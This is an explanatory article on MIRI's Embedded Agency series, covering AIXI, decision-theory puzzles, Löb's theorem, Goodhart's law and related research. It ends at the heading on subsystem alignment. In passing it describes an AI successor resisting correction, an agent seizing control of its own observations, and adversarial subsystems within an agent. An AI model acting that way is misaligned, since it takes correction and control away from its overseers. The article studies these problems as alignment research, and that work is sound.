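# The Embedded Agency sequence by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant

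## How the sequence came about, 2014 to November 2018

*Embedded Agency* is a series of posts about how something can reason and act when it is part of the world it is trying to change. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), released it in October and November 2018. A paper version with the same title followed in February 2019, and a large revision in August 2020. Standard theories of rational choice place the chooser outside the world, as a player is outside a video game, but any real person or machine making decisions is inside it. Demski and Garrabrant sorted the resulting problems into four areas: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. MIRI was already working on all four before the series began.

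MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which at the time did mathematical research meant to make smarter-than-human AI turn out well for people. Its researchers often wrote on LessWrong, a public discussion site about reasoning and AI. In 2018 the LessWrong team built a second site, the AI Alignment Forum, for researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Only members can post there, but *Alignment Newsletter #31* (Shah, 2018) explained that every post also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can reply. The new site replaced MIRI's Agent Foundations Forum, which the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *AI Alignment Forum* dates to around 2015.

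### Agents, environments and updating

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions to bring something about, such as a person or a chess program. The environment is whatever the agent observes and acts on. In the usual formal model, the two take turns. The agent sends out an action, the environment returns an observation, and nothing else passes between them.

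Bayesian updating is the standard account of how such an agent should learn. It starts with a list of hypotheses about the environment and a probability for each. When evidence e comes in, the new probability of hypothesis h is

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

so hypotheses that made the evidence likely gain and the others lose. Suppose a robot wakes up in one of two houses and thinks each equally probable. In house A the kitchen door is open 80% of the time, in house B 20%. The robot finds the door open, and its probability for house A rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it checks again on another day and finds the door open again, the figure goes to about 0.94.

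This works well only if the right house is on the list. If the robot is in a third house, it will still divide its belief between A and B, perhaps with great confidence. The rule also assumes that the robot can work out what each hypothesis implies, which is easy for doors but hopeless for a hypothesis that describes the whole universe. A good part of MIRI's research was about what to do when these conditions fail.

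### The 2014 agenda

MIRI set out that research in a 2014 technical report by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The report starts from three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making sure the agent cooperates with its programmers when they correct their mistakes. It covers only problems that researchers could work on immediately, that few others were studying, that concerned safety in particular, and that people could not safely leave for AI systems to solve later.

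Soares and Fallenstein argued for doing theory first by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, could not be a mere machine, because a machine's steps follow from one another by necessity and chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized player that searches the tree of possible moves and backtracks. No computer can build the whole tree, but Shannon's description let programmers see what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of intelligence in general. They conceded that in many fields the application has come before the theory, but argued that this order is too dangerous where mistakes can kill people.

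They named six research topics, four of them under the heading of reliable agent design.

*Realistic world-models* starts from a model of learning that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A learner sees one bit per turn and must predict the next. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. In this model, the learner is outside the environment it predicts. If the learner is inside the environment, only environments that contain it should count as hypotheses. Soares and Fallenstein had no way to specify which environments these are or how to weight them, and they called this the problem of naturalized induction.

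*Decision theory* was about the meaning of "what would happen if". A deterministic agent in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, so someone has to specify what the world would look like if it took a different one. If an identical copy of the agent exists elsewhere, the copy's action should presumably change in that imagined world too. Soares and Fallenstein left open what should happen with a copy written in a different programming language, or one that matches the agent only 98% of the time.

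*Logical uncertainty* is the uncertainty of a reasoner who knows all the facts but cannot work out what follows from them. Their example was a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory covers someone who does not know which machine is in the box, but it does not cover someone who knows exactly how the machine works and still cannot tell which chute the ball will fall into.

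*Vingean reflection*, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself. A system cannot vet a smarter successor by computing everything the successor would do, because a system able to do that would already be as smart as the successor.

The two remaining topics were *error tolerance* and *value specification*. Error tolerance included corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. One toy problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no motive to cause or prevent the press. Value specification covered how a system could learn what to value.

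Soares and Fallenstein anticipated much of the later series. They described the machine they had in mind as "embedded within and computed by" the same universe it has to learn about. They discussed the lack of a boundary between agent and world under world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty, but still presented these as separate topics.

### Four categories and "other"

Garrabrant regrouped the list in March 2018, seven months before the series. He had taken over the yearly job of predicting MIRI's progress from Soares, and in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) he divided the institute's alignment research into the four areas of the later series plus "other". The predictions use a scale on which 1 means limited progress, 3 modest and 5 sizable.

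| Category in March 2018 | Older categories it took in | Progress 2015, 2016, 2017 | Forecast for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models | Logical uncertainty, naturalized induction | 5, 5, 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | Decision theory | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Robust delegation | Most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value learning | 3, 4, 4 | 2 |
| Subsystem alignment | None | – | 2 |
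| Other | None | – | 2 |

The decision theory heading stayed the same. Subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping a system's parts from pursuing goals at odds with the whole, had no counterpart among the old headings, but the concern was older. Garrabrant's introductory reading for it included "Optimization Daemons", an article that MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in 2016. "Other" mainly covered work closer to machine learning, which MIRI had described in a separate agenda.

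The forecasts were modest, and MIRI called them highly uncertain. It also warned that the new grouping made its earlier predictions look more accurate than they were. For 2016 it had predicted a 1 for Vingean reflection and a 3 each for error tolerance and value specification. The results were 4, 1 and 2, so the first prediction was too low and the other two were too high. Merged into "robust delegation", they appear as a predicted 3 and an actual 4.

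### From "naturalized" to "embedded"

In March 2018 the first row of that table was called "naturalized world-models". MIRI changed the wording on 23 November, after the series was out, to match Garrabrant's new usage. The general subject had also been called "naturalized agency". The word "naturalized" comes from philosophy, where naturalizing a subject such as knowledge means treating it as part of the natural world that science studies.

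MIRI's Rob Bensinger told a reader that MIRI switched from "naturalized" to "embedded" because computer scientists kept asking what "naturalized" meant, and the people at MIRI kept answering "embedded".

The reader had wondered about a link with embodied cognition, the view in philosophy of mind that a thinker's kind of body shapes its thinking. Bensinger thought the connection weak, because even a program with no body to move or sense with runs on physical hardware, which is enough to raise the problems. He considered embedded agency closer to naturalized epistemology and to bounded optimality, the study of the best an agent can do with limited computing power.

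### The drawings and the release

Demski had already used the hand-drawn format of the series in "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated", which he posted earlier in 2018. That post is about a reasoner who assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, and how to stop a "troll" from manipulating those probabilities by choosing which proofs to reveal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) lists it among the sources for embedded world-models. Demski made it as a talk for an AI safety reading group and drew everything by hand because he found PowerPoint boring. Ben Pace then formatted the drawings for LessWrong. The new series covered a far wider subject, and Demski again drew the pictures, this time of robots.

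MIRI and the LessWrong team timed the release to coincide with the launch of the Alignment Forum, which left its test phase on 29 October 2018. That day MIRI (2018) announced on its blog that the series would come out over the coming week, starting with the introduction, "Embedded Agents". The release took ten days. Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018) came out on 31 October. GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists "Embedded World-Models" on 2 November, "Robust Delegation" on 4 November, "Subsystem Alignment" on 6 November and the afterword, "Embedded Curiosities", on 8 November. The gaps left room for the Forum's other series and may have been deliberate, since the Forum opened with three series and a plan for one post a day. Instalments of a series on value learning appeared on 1, 3 and 5 November, and the third series, on a training proposal called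 iterated amplification, started on 10 November.

Each main instalment appeared in two forms. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum carried a short illustrated version, in which most of the words are part of the drawings. MIRI's blog carried a longer text that spells out the arguments and keeps some of the pictures. The text of MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018), for example, has the same date as the drawn post, 4 November, and includes the algebra for one of its proposals. On 15 November the full text appeared on LessWrong as a single post. GreaterWrong (2018) lists its reading time as 54 minutes, compared with one minute for each of the drawn posts on the four areas, presumably because the site cannot count words inside images. Later that month MIRI (2018) told newsletter readers that the series was its "new core introductory resource" for agent foundations, MIRI's name for this line of mathematical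 research.

### A "refactoring" of the older agenda

A reader of the first post, *Embedded Agents*, asked what percentage of the alignment problem embedded agency represents, and what the other big pieces are. Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations team, replied in the comments that he would not give a percentage because he did not want to seem to be justifying his own research in an official capacity. He described the series as "basically a refactoring of Agent Foundations", using a programmer's word for reorganizing code without changing what it does. The problems were mostly the same, but MIRI used to present them as a list of things it wished it understood about aligning AI, and he and Demski now presented them as a single mystery with several parts that nobody understands.

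He compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. He said that other researchers start from a plan for safe AI, look for what is wrong with it and try to fix it, while his team was trying to build up understanding until the problem looked easier. He concluded that his team's kind of work is more likely to help if advanced AI is a long way off, and more likely to stay useful after a big change in how people build AI. Asked about the other major pieces of the problem, he answered, "That is what I am trying to figure out."

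The afterword, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), has the same change of emphasis. Risk from AI still motivates the research, but the series treats its questions as an intellectual puzzle, partly because readers had been linking each research problem too directly to a particular disaster. Demski and Garrabrant worried that developers would build powerful systems while still using confused concepts of what an agent is; they did not expect a future system to go wrong by being "too Bayesian". They also doubted that ordinary progress in AI would clear up the confusion, since capable minds can arise without anyone understanding these questions, as human brains did through evolution.

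"Refactoring" fits some of the old topics better than others. Naturalized induction, logical uncertainty and the puzzle about actions not taken were already about agents inside their worlds, so grouping them under embedded agency changed little. The topics about goals had a different origin. Soares and Fallenstein motivated corrigibility by the likelihood that programmers make mistakes. They also pointed out that an agent rewarded for what it observes will tend to seize control of its observations, and they listed this as a difficulty in addition to the false separation of agent from environment. Demski and Garrabrant needed an extra argument to bring such problems under embeddedness. They argued in *Robust Delegation* that, for an agent inside the world, its future self is one more part of the environment, so keeping its goals over time and building a successor that shares them are not deeply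 different tasks.

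## Alexei and Emmy: the agent outside its world and the agent inside it

The series opens with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on a screen and affects it only with a controller, so the game works like a mathematical function that takes button presses and returns pixels. Alexei is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head and work out what any sequence of presses would do. If he doesn't know which game he is playing, he can hold every possible game in his head and rule out the ones that don't match the screen. He might press some buttons only to help him rule out more games.

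Alexei never has to think about himself. His brain is not in the game, so nothing in the game can damage or improve it. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that he can treat himself as an "unchanging indivisible atom".

Emmy is playing real life. No screen or controller separates her from the world, because she is part of it. Demski and Garrabrant described her as "the universe poking itself". Her decisions are themselves facts about the world. Her head is much smaller than the world, so she can't store an accurate and detailed model of it. She can change how she thinks, for better or worse, and her thinking depends on parts that may go wrong.

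### AIXI, a formula for Alexei

Demski and Garrabrant made the contrast exact with AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI takes turns with its environment in the usual way, except that each action a brings back a reward r, which is a number, as well as an observation o. This goes on until step m. At step k, AIXI chooses its action by this formula, in which the braces show what each operation ranges over:

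aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from right to left, as *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI*, an introductory post on the Alignment Forum, recommends.

- Each q is a program, and each program is one hypothesis about how the environment works. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), so every extra bit halves its weight, 2^(−ℓ(q)).
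- U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The last sum covers only the programs that would answer the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly these observations and rewards. Their combined weight measures how likely that course of events is.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating sums and maxima look ahead. Each Σ averages over what the environment might send back, and each max assumes that the agent will then choose its best next action.
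- The arg max at the front returns the action that begins the best plan.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) traces two of these ideas to philosophers. Epicurus taught that people should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and William of Ockham preferred the simplest. Solomonoff's weighting, which AIXI uses, combines the two.

Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit everything so far. One is 3 bits long and the other 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The first program gives a reward of 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", while the second gives 0 for "left" and 3 for "right". The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for "left" and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for "right", so AIXI goes left. (The formula skips the division and compares 1/8 with 3/32, which gives the same ranking.) If AIXI then receives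 a reward of 1, the second program is ruled out, because it would have given 0.

If there were a second round with the same payoffs, AIXI could tell from its first reward which program was running, whichever button it had pressed. It could then expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 from the second round, compared with 0.8 if it had learned nothing. Because the formula looks ahead, it includes such gains, so AIXI explores when the information is worth having.

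### What Emmy cannot copy

Demski and Garrabrant listed four properties of an embedded agent. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as the environment. Each property makes some part of the calculation above fail, and each led to one of the four areas of the series.

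AIXI can compare "left" with "right" because each program it considers accepts either one as an input. A program for Emmy's world would compute everything in that world, including Emmy, so it would not take her action as an input. If Emmy goes left when the program runs, the output doesn't show what would have happened if she had gone right. The arg max requires a function from actions to rewards, which Emmy doesn't have. Decision theory, as the series uses the term, is about what she could use instead.

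The two programs in the example were short, but a complete hypothesis about Emmy's world would have to describe Emmy, her memory and everything around her. She is too small to store even one such hypothesis. If she uses simplified ones, each will sooner or later predict something false, and AIXI's rule would require her to discard it, so she would soon have none left. The problem of embedded world-models is how to learn under these conditions.

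The maxima for later steps also depend on the assumption that the agent will still choose by the same formula and add up the same rewards. Alexei can count on this because the game can't alter his brain. Emmy may make herself smarter or build a smarter helper, and then she needs some assurance that the result will still pursue her goals, which is the subject of robust delegation.

The formula returns the best action without describing the machinery that searches for it. Emmy has to search with the parts she has, and if one of those parts starts searching on its own, it may look for something slightly different from what she wants. The sequence calls this the problem of subsystem alignment.

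Demski and Garrabrant warned against treating the four properties as separate categories, because they are "very entangled with each other". Emmy can improve herself only because she consists of parts that she can alter. A world much larger than Emmy might also contain a second Emmy running the same code. When one goes left, so does the other, so the action enters the world in two places. The difference in size, which matters for world-models, can therefore also leave Emmy without clean channels, which is a problem for decision theory.

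The areas also build on one another. *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), the single-post edition, presents the four near its end as a series of obstacles. Emmy doesn't know how to think about a world larger than herself. To the extent that she can, she still doesn't know how to think about the consequences of her actions. If she managed that, she wouldn't know how to think about what she wants, and even if she did, she couldn't reliably produce the actions that would get it.

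Some of the sorting is debatable. One reader of that edition found it odd to list ontological crises under embedded world-models, because they thought a dualistic agent could face one too. An ontological crisis happens when an agent discovers that its model or its goal uses concepts that don't match the real world. The reader's objection seems right, since Alexei could want to collect "coins" and then learn that the game contains only patterns of pixels.

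### A foil and a model

Demski and Garrabrant called agents like Alexei and AIXI dualistic. Others call them Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances. For AIXI, the difference between agent and environment is mathematical. Every environment it considers is computable, meaning that some program could run it, but no program can run AIXI exactly, so none of AIXI's hypotheses contains AIXI.

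Hutter's side accepts this. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, lists among AIXI's shortcomings that it cannot consider itself "embedded" in its environment or consider other AIXI agents. Hutter used the word differently in 2012, when he described AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment. He meant only that AIXI acts on the environment and gets rewards from it, which is also true of Alexei and his game.

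Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as a contrast to Emmy, but also as an example of the kind of theory they want. They wrote that when they look at AIXI they feel they "really understand how Alexei works", and they would like to understand Emmy equally well.

Demski and Garrabrant's objection is therefore that some of the features that make AIXI impossible to run also make it too unlike the agents it should explain. They accept that a model can be useful even if nobody can run it. They imagined a programmer who objects that a theorist's model would take far too long to compute. The theorist replies, much as Soares and Fallenstein had argued from Shannon's chess player, that the model is there to explain the programs people can run, and Demski and Garrabrant sided with the theorist. But an approximation to AIXI that needs less computation still models an agent like Alexei, outside its world. One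 such program played all its games from outside. Hutter reported that it had learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, the third instalment, was more pessimistic, arguing that a proper treatment of embeddedness would make theories like AIXI irrelevant or useless. If so, AIXI is useful only as a contrast, and looking for an embedded version of it is a mistake.

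### Can a part contain the whole?

Demski and Garrabrant wrote that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". To model the world in every detail, Emmy would have to model herself in every detail, and that model would be as big as she is, leaving no room for anything else.

Another reader of the full-text edition objected that this isn't necessarily true. Many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, so in principle an agent could contain a perfect picture of a world larger than itself. The reader trusted that there was a real problem but thought the passage explained it badly. Someone replied that the fractal needs an infinite set, while real computers have finite memory. Part of an infinite set can have as many elements as the whole. For example, the even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, but you can pair the two sets off one to one (2 with 1, 4 with 2, 6 with 3,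 and so on). You can't do this with a finite set, such as ten objects, and only some of its elements.

The reply works for a model that has to track every detail. An agent with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible states, while a world of 20 bits has more than a million, so the agent can't have a separate state for each state of the world. But a short description may still be possible. A third commenter asked, "What about quines?" A quine is a program that prints its own source code, and Demski and Garrabrant use the same trick in one of their examples. If the laws of Emmy's world were simple, she could perhaps write down both the laws and her own code, so the slogan is too strong as a claim about descriptions. Prediction would still be difficult, because she would have to work out what follows from the laws and her code, and that includes her own reasoning.

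### Does AIXI really fail?

By 2025, people had long assumed that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent. Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo reported on LessWrong that he had looked for a solid formal proof and could not find one (Wyeth, 2025). He and Hutter then wrote a short paper on the question, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025).

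Ordinary AIXI predicts only what the environment sends back and takes its own actions as given. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct fix, called joint AIXI, which predicts actions and responses together, so the same laws have to account for both. Its own actions then count as evidence about its world. Researchers usually assumed that this approach would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

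None of the programs on joint AIXI's list can perform the calculation that produces its actions, so part of the record comes from outside its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything useful about such actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

They then considered a very simple environment with two buttons, 0 and 1, where the reward is always the number on the button just pressed. They proved that for some sequences of presses, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule, and the probability it gives to the full run of correct rewards falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids this because one of its programs copies the action to the reward, so the probability it gives to the correct run can never fall below that program's starting weight.

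A small correction, rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to 1, changes the result. Without it they add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Suppose the correct reward has probability 0.6, the wrong one has 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 is the chance that the record ends there. Rescaling raises the correct reward's probability to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Wyeth and Hutter proved that with this rescaling the predictions converge on the truth in every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

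How joint AIXI would behave in practice is also unknown, because it chooses its own actions and may never choose the harmful sequences. The paper therefore replaces a common assumption with a proof that the uncorrected version fails in the worst case, which is much weaker than a proof that AIXI's method cannot work from inside the world.

In a follow-up post, *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), Wyeth conceded that "it seems MIRI had a point about this one" and went through other complaints. One came from Soares, who described a box of ten prizes. An agent may take one prize, or do a very long computation to crack the box and take all ten, but the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argued that AIXI can't handle this because it doesn't understand that a piece of hardware computes it. Wyeth disagreed, arguing that a practical approximation to AIXI would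 learn from experience when to expect heat, as it learns anything else.

He thought another example was better. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and in some rooms the radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its future actions and never predicts them. The later maxima in its formula build in the assumption that it will act as planned. This objection still holds, at least for the original AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter's modified version recalculates at every step what it would have chosen, so it can treat the corrupted actions as events in its environment.

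Another remedy is for the agent to plan only one step ahead and predict its later actions like any other event. Wyeth illustrated the drawback with an agent that wants to get to another island and is an excellent swimmer, but could also choose to sink once in the water. If it isn't sure that it will swim as planned, it may never jump in, and then it never finds out that it would have swum.

An older remedy for the mismatch between AIXI and its hypotheses came from MIRI. In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor gave AIXI's hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. The agent is then no more powerful than the environments it considers, which can include worlds that contain the agent. Wyeth and Hutter wrote that this "neatly resolves the problems" in their paper. *Embedded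 Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this remedy. Its agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent, facing an exact copy of itself, can expect the copy to do whatever it does, so it has a reason to cooperate. This is fairly strong evidence against the view that theories like AIXI have no embedded counterpart.

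Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had moved further from AIXI by defining a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes and can modify. Demski and Garrabrant objected that this measure relies on a superintelligent designer who looks at the world from outside and selects an agent to put in it. In the most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits in the environment's memory, and Wyeth and Hutter were not convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

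The agents with reflective oracles still have unlimited computing power, so they are not small the way Emmy is. Wyeth no longer believes AIXI theory can directly address being small, since AIXI would never need a calculator or a notepad. He separates limits on computing power from problems such as radiation, and asks how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act. He admits there may be no good answer. Any agent inside a universe with limited computing power is limited too, so the result could be a "theory of nothing".

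## The four problems the introduction sets out

The introduction to *Embedded Agency* gives each of the four areas a short description and a list of open problems, and the later instalments work through examples. Demski and Garrabrant regard the four as parts of one problem. The order of the instalments supports this, because each area ends in a difficulty that belongs to the next.

### Decision theory

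Emmy has no function from actions to outcomes, so she needs another way to work out what would have happened if she had acted differently. The introduction lists three open problems in this area. One is logical counterfactuals, or how to reason about taking action B when you can prove that you will take action A. Another is how to choose in a world that contains copies of you or reliable predictions of you. The third is logical updatelessness, which means making updateless decision theory work for an agent that can't foresee everything its beliefs imply.

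The main example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program, A, and its world is another program, U, which pays out whatever A takes. Each program can refer to the other's code, by the same trick that lets a quine print itself. A works as follows:

1. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if A takes 5, U pays x, and if A takes 10, U pays y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
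2. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5.
3. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If A searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though you would not expect a proof that $5 is the better choice.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If □P means "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

If you can prove that the existence of a proof of P implies P, then you can prove P. Let P be the statement "if A takes 5, U pays 5, and if A takes 10, U pays 0".

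- Suppose P is provable. A will then find a proof and, since 5 is greater than 0, take the $5.
- U pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
- The second half is true as well. In formal logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and A does not take the $10.
- So if P is provable, P is true. A knows both programs and can prove this too.
- By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

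Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. A takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would pay nothing, and the proof is correct only because A takes the $5.

One reader asked why the same argument couldn't prove that $10 is better. Demski answered that the asymmetry comes from A's code, which looks for a reason to take the $5 and otherwise takes the $10. A more even-handed agent could act on the first proof it finds in either direction, but its choice would then depend on the search order. If it tries short proofs first, it gets this example right. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer as the world gets harder to predict, so in a more complicated world the agent may find a spurious one first. Another reader saw nothing wrong with the result, because nobody had written A to pick the option that pays most. Demski replied that an agent's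 design is supposed to do well, that someone unfamiliar with spurious proofs might write A by accident, and that something like it had once been "seriously proposed".

A common objection is that real agents are never certain of their own behaviour. Even a machine that knows its code perfectly can't be sure that its hardware will run the code correctly. Demski and Garrabrant replied that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can often go through the same proof for the case where it does. They added that uncertainty doesn't guarantee that an agent's expectations are reasonable. Suppose a robot almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to come with all the other effects of the damage, so it will keep going left for a bad reason.

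Uncertainty alone doesn't solve the problem. A stronger remedy is for the agent to act at random occasionally and learn from the results. This often works, but a random act can have different consequences from the same act done routinely. For example, an employer who can read the code of applicants for a security guard job might forgive a random theft, which the employer can't foresee, but would never hire a guard who steals on purpose. Random exploration is therefore unreliable when others can predict the agent.

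Updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to, handles such cases better. Suppose Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If the card is low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she always hides her card, she loses only 25 cents, so before the draw she would commit to hiding it.

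This requires an earlier self who could foresee every situation. Emmy is too small for that, so she first needs a way to model a world larger than herself.

### Embedded world-models

The introduction lists logical uncertainty, ontological crises and multi-level modelling as open problems about how an agent models a world that contains it. Multi-level modelling means using several models of the same world at different levels of detail, with some way of moving between them.

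Many of the guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. One guarantee holds without it. Think of each hypothesis h as an expert who makes forecasts, and of its starting probability π(h) as the agent's initial trust in that expert. The agent's own forecast is an average of the experts' forecasts, weighted by trust. If h gave the evidence e a probability of h(e), the agent must have given it at least π(h) × h(e). Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so in bits

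agent's loss ≤ h's loss + log₂(1/π(h))

For an expert with a starting probability of 1/8, the last term is 3, so that expert can out-predict the agent by at most 3 bits in total, however long the record gets. This holds even if none of the experts is right.

Other guarantees fail when no hypothesis is true. The agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever or fail to match how often things happen, and it may badly misjudge averages, hidden quantities and causes. For an example of the swings, suppose an agent predicting a fair coin considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 3/4 of the time or 1/4 of the time, and starts with equal trust in both. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first, and each tail divides them by three, so when heads are ten ahead, the odds are 59,049 to 1. The lead keeps changing, so the agent will become almost certain of one false hypothesis,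 then of the other, over and over. Even so, its total log loss never exceeds that of either hypothesis by more than 1 bit.

Accurate forecasts also don't guarantee good actions. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that the known proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability.

Even if Emmy had the right hypothesis, she would still face logical uncertainty, because she couldn't work out most of what follows from it. This affects ordinary learning as well as mathematics. If Emmy doesn't know what a hypothesis predicts, she can't tell how much the evidence supports it.

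Emmy could try giving probabilities to mathematical statements and updating whenever she proves something. In 2020, Demski added a fuller explanation of why this fails. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computer program can consistently settle every statement in a rich enough mathematical theory, so no probabilities she can compute will agree with everything that follows from such a theory. None of her hypotheses is entirely correct, so realizability fails again, and her beliefs can swing as they did with the coin.

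The usual test of good probabilities is that nobody can offer you a set of bets on which you are sure to lose. Emmy can't pass it, because someone who has worked out more consequences than she has can always exploit her. In 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a weaker standard, called logical induction, under which only bets based on quick calculations count. Logical induction is an early attempt at a theory of learning that includes mathematical uncertainty.

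Alexei could also face ontological crises, in which an agent's concepts turn out not to match the world, but Emmy is more exposed to them. She is too small to do without high-level models of things like tables and chairs. Demski and Garrabrant suggested that everything people value exists only in such models. People can therefore keep their values when physicists change their minds about atoms, but it is less clear what should happen to those values when the high-level model changes.

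Bayesian updating is also the main theory of how an agent stays a single agent over time. If an agent updates in any other way, its actions on Monday may work against its actions on Tuesday. Emmy can't do exact Bayesian updating, so she can't assume that her future self will cooperate with her.

### Robust delegation

Emmy's future self is one example of a successor, an agent that takes on another agent's goals and may be much smarter. The original agent has all the power at first, because it decides what the successor will be like, but the successor has all the power later because it is more intelligent. In 2020 Demski added comparisons to royal succession and to organizations that lose sight of their purpose.

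Garrabrant admitted in a comment on MIRI's *Robust Delegation* that choosing a successor seems less basic to agency than making decisions or having models. But he considered it the same problem as keeping your own goals. He wrote that the two feel different because people find it much easier to change gradually than to copy themselves and alter the copy.

The introduction's open problems in robust delegation are Vingean reflection, value learning and corrigibility. MIRI compared the successor's task in value learning to helping a toddler, who may seem to want almost anything if you ask in the right way. Corrigibility is difficult because the successor's own goals give it a reason to resist changes.

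Vingean reflection is about trusting an agent whose actions you can't predict. When you drive to a new city, you may plan the route but not every step, and you trust your future self with the rest. This trust is hard to justify formally. Suppose Emmy acts only when she can prove that an action is safe, and wants to build a successor that does the same. She can't check its actions in advance, so she has to rely on a general rule that whatever it proves is true. If it uses the same logic as she does, she has to accept "if P is provable, then P is true" for every statement P. By Löb's theorem, she could then prove every statement, including 0 = 1. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning is therefore inconsistent. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

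Emmy could instead trust her future self without a reason, but this leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose she has to press a button once, on any day she likes. On Monday she trusts that she will press it later, so she doesn't press it. On Tuesday she does the same, and so on forever. Her beliefs never contradict one another, but they are false, because she never presses the button. A good theory would have to avoid both problems. The results Demski and Garrabrant knew of covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any outcome above a certain threshold.

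A successor also needs a goal. People can't state exactly what they want, so they would have to use a proxy, something measurable that usually correlates with it. Goodhart's law is that such a correlation tends to break down when people use it for control. It has at least four forms: regressional, where the proxy is an imperfect guide, so the options that score highest tend to be worse than expected; extremal, where strong optimization leads to unusual cases in which the proxy no longer works; causal, where raising the proxy doesn't achieve the goal, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain; and adversarial, where another agent manipulates the proxy.

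Bayesian reasoning can correct for the first form. Suppose true scores are usually within a point or two of 0, but every reported score is either 10 too high or 10 too low. If the reported score is 10.5, the true score is almost certainly 0.5 and not 20.5. But this correction depends on the agent's assumptions about the scores, so it needs realizability, which Emmy doesn't have.

The adversarial form is relevant even to an agent that is only building a helper if the agent searches through a large enough range of possible helpers, because some of them will be adversaries. The same thing can happen when an agent searches for a way to solve part of a problem, in which case the adversary is inside the agent.

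### Subsystem alignment

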